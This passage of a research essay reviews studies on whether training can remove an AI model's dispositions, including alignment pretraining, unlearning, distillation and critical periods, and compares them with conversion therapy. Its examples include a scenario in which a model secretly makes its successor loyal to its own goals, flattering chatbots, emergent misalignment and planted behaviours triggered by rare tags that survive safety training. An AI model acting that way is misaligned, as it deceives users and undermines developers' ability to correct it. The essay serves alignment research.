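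Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested tendencies more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that models learn how an AI system is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or seize power. They wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad choice. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers want or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

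The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, for about $35,000 each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For others, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced dilemmas like those in the scenarios and chose either well or badly. Some models got these documents throughout training, some only in the last tenth, and some only in a short extra stage at the end. Every model then went through the same fine-tuning, on about 2 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies.

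The table shows how often the models made the bad choice. The last column is for fine-tuned models given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in the last tenth | 6% | 24% | 14% |
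| Good examples in an extra stage | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples in the last tenth | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad examples in an extra stage | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though the model with good examples was also trained on all the ordinary stories about malicious machines. The difference remained after fine-tuning. With the instruction, the model trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples throughout.

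The figures in the table may reflect learned answers to particular dilemmas rather than a broader tendency, because the researchers had written about 2,800 documents on the theme of each scenario. But the rate before fine-tuning also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on 1,503 other scenarios for which no documents existed. The effect still seems limited to situations of roughly this kind. Good examples hardly changed the models' answers on a test of the five main personality traits, and stories with kind AI characters in everyday settings had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in a real task.

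### A model that read bad examples and ended up better

The results for bad examples do not fit the expectation that a model's early training will show in its later behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on bad examples throughout did worse than the model trained on ordinary text, at 51 per cent against 45. After fine-tuning it did better, at 27 per cent against 35. On the scenarios without matching documents, both models scored 40 per cent before fine-tuning, and afterwards the one trained on bad examples scored 19 per cent against 29 for the other.

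Tice and colleagues suggest that reading many bad examples early on makes the behaviour easier for later training to target, which would fit the studies of toxic text. The distinction between ability and inclination may also help explain this. Early bad examples seem to have taught the model a lot about misbehaviour while making it only slightly more inclined to misbehave, and that knowledge could have helped fine-tuning counter the inclination. Bad examples near the end of training increased the inclination much more, which may be why those models stayed worse than the baseline.

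It could also be an accident of one training run, since the researchers trained each version only once. They also saw the same model's bad choices fall sharply at the start of the last tenth of training, although the share of bad examples in its text hadn't changed, and they couldn't explain why.

Tice and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how well the effects of pretraining last. In the first, they trained the fine-tuned models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and code. The models mostly kept the tendencies they had after fine-tuning, although the theory of elasticity predicts that they would drift back towards those of the pretrained models. In the second, training on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The model with good examples was not clearly better protected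 than the others.

### How early the change has to come

A developer can add good examples to an existing model if they work late in training, but has to build a new model if they only work from the beginning. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, most of the benefit before fine-tuning came from the last tenth of training, and late examples had a stronger effect than examples spread throughout. After fine-tuning, good examples in the last tenth achieved about four fifths of the improvement when the model was instructed to be harmless, but only half without that instruction. The short extra stage did nearly as well as good examples throughout, with less than a tenth as many of them. Nobody has explained why it beat the longer late stage.

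In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence for starting early. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of their training documents. In each comment, a speaker with a fixed set of values responded in the first person to the preceding text. The researchers trained one model with 3 billion weights on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end, then fine-tuned both to answer in that speaker's voice.

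The model that started early followed the written values more closely. It also chose better in dilemmas the comments did not cover, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model that started late did no better in these dilemmas than one that had never read the comments. When the researchers ranked the values behind each model's choices, truthfulness and justice came first for the early model, and learning and creativity for the late one. In these dilemmas, starting early gave an advantage of about 4 percentage points in a smaller model that had read less text, and 19 points in the larger one.

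Late comments did, however, make the model at least as good as the early one at refusing disguised or reworded harmful requests. A late addition may be enough to teach behaviour in familiar kinds of situation, while values that carry over to unfamiliar ones may take longer exposure. This would reconcile the two studies, because the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* closely resembled the test. But the studies used different kinds of text and different tests, and even the larger models were small by current standards.

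Starting early was also not enough by itself. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary assistant replies instead of replies in the speaker's voice, the benefits shrank. The values were presumably still in the network, but they influenced the assistant's replies less.

### Distilling into a fresh network

The Korean experiment suggests an option between retraining and unlearning. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then distilled it into a student with random starting weights. The student learned what the teacher still did, but little of the ability that unlearning had only suppressed. It relearned that ability much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

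The student can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had damaged the teacher's addition and subtraction too, and distillation from that teacher worked less well. A tendency that still showed in the teacher's answers would pass to the student, because the student copies those answers. A tendency that appeared only in response to a rare tag might not pass on if the tag never came up during distillation. These claims about tendencies are guesses, because the experiments covered only languages, arithmetic and factual knowledge.

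Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network without wiping it completely. They computed each new starting weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

The number α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the random part. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if both are 1, only random numbers remain. With α at 0.6, β at 0.1, and a random number of 0.2, an old weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.21. Distillation from the undamaged teacher then repairs the network.

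The more of the old network they discarded, the longer the repair took and the harder it was to restore the lost ability. An α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, the method made relearning as slow as in a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing that such training takes, and required labelling only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text as wanted or unwanted.

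Those figures come from very small models. When the researchers applied a mild version of the method to Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights, the model became harder to retrain on dangerous biology and computer security, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88 per cent. Other methods involved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, because they distilled it on text equal to only 0.015 per cent of its original training data.

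### Changed or replaced

Suppose a developer finds that a chatbot flatters its users, trains a new network on different text, and releases it under the old name. The new network doesn't flatter anyone. It isn't obvious whether the developer has changed the model or replaced it.

The case for calling this replacement rather than change is that none of the new network's weights came from the old one. If the developer kept the old network, they could run both side by side, which would be impossible if one had turned into the other. The old network would still flatter people, just as raising a second child to be honest doesn't make the first one honest. Distillation into random weights also seems to be replacement, because teaching a student doesn't change the teacher.

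However, people often use "the model" to mean the chatbot they know by its name, manner and abilities, rather than a particular set of weights. If the new network learned from mostly the same text, it will give similar answers to most questions, and users may notice only that the flattery has stopped. In that sense the chatbot has changed, just as a newspaper can become more conservative even though everyone who wrote for it twenty years ago has left.

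Both descriptions can be true, because the chatbot and the network are different things. But full retraining doesn't test a network's plasticity, because a network that starts from random weights has no old disposition to change.

Partial damage makes the boundary between changing a network and replacing it less clear. As α rises from 0 to 1, the old network gradually disappears and the lost ability gradually becomes harder to recover. A network that keeps four fifths of every weight seems to be the old one with some damage, and one that keeps a hundredth seems new. These results show no point between them where change becomes replacement, and any exact line would be arbitrary.

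The extra stage in the experiment by Tice and colleagues is a clearer example of change. This stage continued training a finished pretrained model on a billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI systems. After fine-tuning, the model made the bad choice 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a model without the extra stage, and its average score on tests of general ability was only 2 points lower. The extra stage adjusted the original weights instead of starting from new ones, so this was the same network with different behaviour across thousands of situations. Without a relearning test, though, nobody can tell whether the old tendency was gone or only suppressed.

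## Whether the human finding predicts anything about networks

The failure to show that change efforts alter people's attractions is evidence about networks only if whatever keeps attractions in place also operates in networks. Similarly, if a neighbour's car won't start because the night was cold, yours may not start either, but that doesn't follow if the neighbour forgot to buy petrol.

The failure of attempts to change sexual orientation has at least three possible explanations. Orientation may form early in life and then be unaffected by later experience. The methods people have tried may not affect whatever produces it. Or deep dispositions may resist change in general, in both people and networks. Each explanation implies something different about networks, and more than one could be partly right.

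### Whether orientation forms early

Some older theories held that people learn homosexuality from others, through recruitment or by copying a relative. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sexual Orientation*, the evidence has not supported these theories, and researchers now pay more attention to hormones before birth. In animals, exposure before birth to hormones typical of the other sex is associated with sexual behaviour typical of that sex in adulthood. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Female Sexual Orientation* cites strong evidence of a similar link in women with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a condition that exposes them before birth to high levels of androgens such as testosterone.

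Men with older brothers are also somewhat more likely to be gay. *The motivational architecture of sexual orientation across development and evolutionary persistence* cites an analysis of 5,390 men in which the odds were about 38 per cent higher for those with an older brother. If 3 per cent of men without older brothers were gay, about 4 per cent of men with an older brother would be. The leading explanation is that carrying a boy can change how a mother's immune system responds to male fetuses in later pregnancies, which may affect their brain development.

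*Sexual Orientation and Cognitive Ability* points out that no study has measured androgens before birth and then followed the same people to learn their orientation, which leaves a large gap in the hormonal evidence. Any influence of fetal androgens on orientation may also differ between the sexes. In *Fetal Androgens and Human Sexual Orientation*, Pasterski (2017) discusses Breedlove's claim that fetal androgens contribute to women's attractions but that there is no evidence they do so in men, and argues for a different reading of the studies.

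Even firm evidence of an early influence on orientation would leave open whether later experience can change it. Children learn their first language early too, but some Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognised Korean, though they had lived in Korea for up to eight years. Some people's attractions also shift in adulthood. An early influence would explain why change efforts fail only if orientation formed during a critical period, a stretch of early development whose effects later experience can't undo. The corresponding prediction for networks is that early training should fix some dispositions so firmly that later training can't change them, even though it can adjust every weight.

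### Early training that later training can't repair

A child born with a cataract may never see well with the affected eye, even after surgery. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, gave networks a similar handicap by training them to recognise objects in blurred photographs. They blurred each photograph by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. After a certain number of passes through the blurred photographs, they trained each network for 160 more passes on clear ones.

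If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the networks never fully recovered. They made up to three times as many errors as a network trained on clear photographs throughout. Forty passes of blur did the most harm when they began around the 30th pass, and little or none when they began much later.

Other early handicaps had no lasting effect. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs or scrambled labels recovered quickly once the photographs or labels were back to normal. Achille and colleagues think this is because blur destroys the fine detail that the middle layers normally process. A network trained on blurred photographs comes to rely on its top layers instead, and after a while it can no longer switch back. Turning a photograph upside down keeps the detail, so the middle layers develop as usual.

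*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the same kind of effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Critical periods therefore don't require a biological clock, and this explanation of the human finding could in principle apply to networks. But a tendency to flatter seems more like a scrambled label than blur, because it concerns what a network does with what it recognises rather than whether it can recognise it.

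Language models give more direct evidence. People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) found neither pattern in two models with about 130 million weights each. Models that started English only after learning German or Finnish ended up at least as good at English as models that learned both languages together from the start. The models rapidly lost almost all of their first language once training in it stopped. Increasing the training from 6 passes through each language's text to 48 did not prevent this loss.

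The researchers could create a critical period only by adding a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the first language. The models then kept more of that language and learned English less well. With a strong enough penalty, they kept nearly all of the first language and learned almost no English.

### A trace of a forgotten language

A model may retain traces of a language it seems to have lost. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) simulated international adoption with speech recognition models of 109 million weights. They trained a model on German recordings, then switched abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates in French, the model predicted German text with 25.9 per cent accuracy. A model that received shuffled recordings scored 25.4 per cent, so by then the first model was getting almost no information from the German recordings. Its accuracy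 in French eventually reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model trained only on French.

The researchers then taught both models German. The "adopted" model reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so the advantage came from early German and not just from an early second language. When the researchers swapped layers between the adopted and French-only models, the advantage shrank most if they swapped the earliest layers, which process raw sound.

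Human adoptees show a similar pattern. People born in Korea and raised in Sweden or the Netherlands relearn the sounds of Korean faster than other people learn them. Their advantage doesn't extend to Korean grammar, where adoptees in Sweden did worse than other Swedish speakers.

Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the earliest layers resist change because all the later layers depend on what they compute. But with the same saving, the network in the earlier example, which learned to flatter from 1,000 examples, would still need about 857 to learn it again. By that standard, most of the German was gone, and what survived was more like familiarity with German sounds than a hidden ability to understand German.

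If there were a window for forming a model's values, the earliest start should give the best results. The evidence is mixed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models gave the safest ordinary replies when developers introduced safety material in the middle of pretraining. Starting at the beginning was better only when developers also used a method that steers the model towards safer text as it writes. Minder and colleagues found that values taught early carried over better to new dilemmas, and they cite other studies in which early material held up better against later fine-tuning. Timing clearly matters, but none of this work has found a point after which a model's tendencies can no longer change.

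### Networks that gradually stop learning

Networks can also lose plasticity gradually. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then trained it on another pair, and so on through 2,000 pairs of similar average difficulty. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the last, which is about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers.

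This differs from forgetting, because the network was always tested on the pair it had just practised. In related experiments, many of the network's units became dormant, hardly ever responding to any input. Dohare and colleagues therefore tried resetting the least-used units to random values during training. In one experiment, this replaced about one unit in the final layer every 200 updates. Each new unit started with no influence on the network's answers, so it didn't disturb what the network had already learned.

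With these resets, the network kept its ability to learn throughout the tests. A penalty that kept the weights small also worked well. Dohare and colleagues conclude that ordinary training methods cause loss of plasticity, and that it is not intrinsic to networks of this kind. Complete resets are less useful in language models. *FIRE* (2026) reports that a small language model did no better after a complete reset than without one.

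In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Training on the other languages at first sped up the learning of Vietnamese in all but the smallest models, and later slowed it. The models with 5 and 12 million weights began to decline after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million after the seventh. Three of the models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause.

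The researchers fitted a formula for the point where the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent individual words, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. For a model with a billion weights, T is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling the number of weights delays the decline by about 77 per cent, so larger models can be trained on more tokens before the decline, but fewer tokens per weight.

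### Fragile, not rigid

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found signs of a decline at about that point in a real model. OLMo-1B has about a billion weights, and its developers published snapshots from throughout its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the snapshots that had trained longer did better on standard tests. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3 per cent worse on several tests than the one from 2.3 trillion, and no better than one from 1.5 trillion. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

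When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of much smaller models, those with more pretraining got worse by a larger amount. Fine-tuning with steps of a fixed size had the same effect. The overtrained models were "harder to fine-tune" because each change did more damage to their existing abilities, although they changed readily enough.

The researchers explain this with a very simple network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose someone adds random noise to its weights after training. Learning one more feature, of strength σ, changes the noisy network's loss by roughly:

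cσ − σ²

Learning a feature of strength σ changes the noisy network's loss by cσ − σ², where c grows with the amount of noise. The σ² term is the benefit of knowing the feature, and cσ is the extra harm from noise now that there is one more feature for it to disturb. If c is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 changes the loss by 1 − 4 = −3, which is a large improvement. A feature of strength 0.2 changes it by 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the noisy network would have done better without it. Long pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, and eventually the harm from adding one exceeds the benefit.

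This result is a poor match for sexual orientation, because change efforts fail to change people's attractions rather than changing them and damaging unrelated abilities. It may still help explain why safety training is often shallow. Springer and colleagues found that smaller steps can limit the damage, but that the model then sometimes learns the new task less well. A developer who wants to protect a heavily trained model's abilities therefore has a reason to change it as little as possible.

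Loss of plasticity has not made large models hard to change so far. The formula from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predicts that a model with 8 billion weights will start to lose plasticity after about 10 trillion tokens of training. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, according to Springer and colleagues. Yet in the rebound experiments by Huang and colleagues, a few thousand examples were enough to change the behaviour of its close relative Llama 3.1 8B, and to change it back. The formula may not hold for a model 25 times larger than any the researchers tested. Even if it does, it predicts only when learning starts to get harder.

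### Whether the methods reach the cause

Attempts to change a person's attractions rely on conversation, effort and experience. Nobody has identified exactly what in the brain produces those attractions, so no treatment can target it. If the main influences come before birth, a therapist who tries to undo something the client learned from other people may also be looking for a cause that doesn't exist.

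How a trait began doesn't determine what can change it, though. Short-sightedness runs in families, but a surgeon can correct it. People learn their accents entirely from others, and many adults can't lose theirs. So the reviews of biology make it more plausible that the methods miss their target, but they don't prove it.

If this explanation is right, the prediction for networks depends on the method used to change them. A prompt, the text a model receives along with a question, changes none of its weights. An instruction not to flatter can stop the flattery, but the model remains just as disposed to flatter when the instruction is absent. Light fine-tuning changes the weights, but it may stop as soon as the model gives good answers to the training examples. We can't infer much from either method about longer training on examples from every situation where the tendency appears.

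Training can reach every weight, but a gradient step changes a disposition only to the extent that the training examples bring it out. This explains why safety training could miss a planted behaviour that only a rare tag triggered, and why it had little effect on the later words of a reply until researchers added examples that covered them.

The prediction is therefore accurate about behaviour, but less accurate about what produces it. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a bilingual network to behave as if it knew only English. It still relearned Korean quickly, although the training could change every weight and included Korean text. Thorough training can leave much of what a network has learned in place, and removing what remains may require damaging or resetting the weights.

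### Whether deep dispositions resist change in general

This explanation is circular if "deep" just means "hard to change". "Deep" needs a separate meaning, such as having affected behaviour in many situations for a long time. Orientation and neuroticism are both deep in that sense.

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that deeper dispositions are harder to change. Neuroticism is broad and usually long-standing, but treatment reduces it a little, and the reduction seems to last. A rat's fear of a single tone is narrow and may be only a day old, but it can return after dozens of trials without a shock. If depth made dispositions resist change, the fear should be easier to get rid of than the neuroticism. Therapy does leave most of a person's neuroticism in place, but the same is often true of treatment for shallow dispositions, so depth explains little.

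Networks fit the human finding even less well. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, further training on correct health advice seems to have reduced its broad malice more than its narrow habit of writing insecure code, so the broader tendency was easier to change.

A more promising version is based on dependence instead of breadth. If many of a network's abilities depend on something, changing it will damage them, so training that also rewards those abilities will tend to preserve it. That would explain why blur did lasting harm and why traces of German survived in the layers that process sound. It also predicts that training can change a tendency like flattery, unless other abilities depend on the same parts of the network. The fine-tuning results mostly fit this prediction, since models often changed their manner and kept most of their abilities. It is unknown whether anything like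 this holds for sexual orientation.

### How the two cases differ

Gradient training calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weight directly. A therapist can only talk, arrange experiences or, in some treatments, give drugs, and then wait for the brain to change itself. This is the most important difference because it affects whether the methods reach the cause of a disposition. It is a reason to expect deeper change in networks, at least for tendencies that show up in training.

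The amount of training is both a similarity and a difference between people and networks. Weekly therapy for two years comes to about 100 hours, less than 1 per cent of a person's waking time in that period. Safety training is also a very small amount of training compared with pretraining. If efforts to change people fail because they are too brief, light safety training may fail for the same reason. But a developer can train a network for a hundred times longer, which isn't possible with therapy.

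Developers can also save copies of a network and restore one if a change goes wrong, whereas a person harmed by an attempt to change them can't be restored this way. Saved copies let a developer try many methods at little risk, though they don't make a disposition any easier to remove. Anyone who has an old copy can also bring back the removed behaviour.

Wanting to change was evidently not enough for the people in the study by Lefevor and colleagues. Gradient training doesn't depend on anything like a wish, because each step follows from the loss, whatever the model outputs about change. Reinforcement learning can still fail to correct a tendency that never shows in the model's own replies, even if the model has no wish to resist.

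### A warning about measurement

The comparison with conversion therapy is more useful as a warning about evidence than as a prediction about networks. Researchers in both fields mistook compliance for change. Many early studies of change efforts relied on behaviour or on what people said about themselves, and researchers often judged unlearning and safety training in networks by a model's answers alone. Later tests on networks recovered much of what had seemed to be gone.

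The warning is against assuming that a disposition has gone because nobody can see it any more. It holds even if people and networks resist change for completely different reasons. The mistake is easy to make, as the adopted speech model shows. Its German seemed to have gone but still gave it a head start later.

It would be the same mistake in reverse to assume, from the history of conversion therapy, that every well-behaved model is hiding its real tendencies. We would expect good behaviour whether training had removed those tendencies or only suppressed them. The history is a reason to run further tests, but it gives no grounds for expecting a particular result.

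Researchers working on networks may not need the comparison. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed in 1989, without any evidence about sexual orientation, that networks could quickly relearn what they seemed to have forgotten. The human case mainly adds a vivid example of how long a whole field can go without distinguishing what is lost from what only seems lost.

Researchers who study networks also have a much better remedy, since they can run a relearning test on a copy of a model and then delete the copy. Spitzer had no way to check his participants' accounts, but someone who declares a model changed after checking only its answers could usually have run this test.
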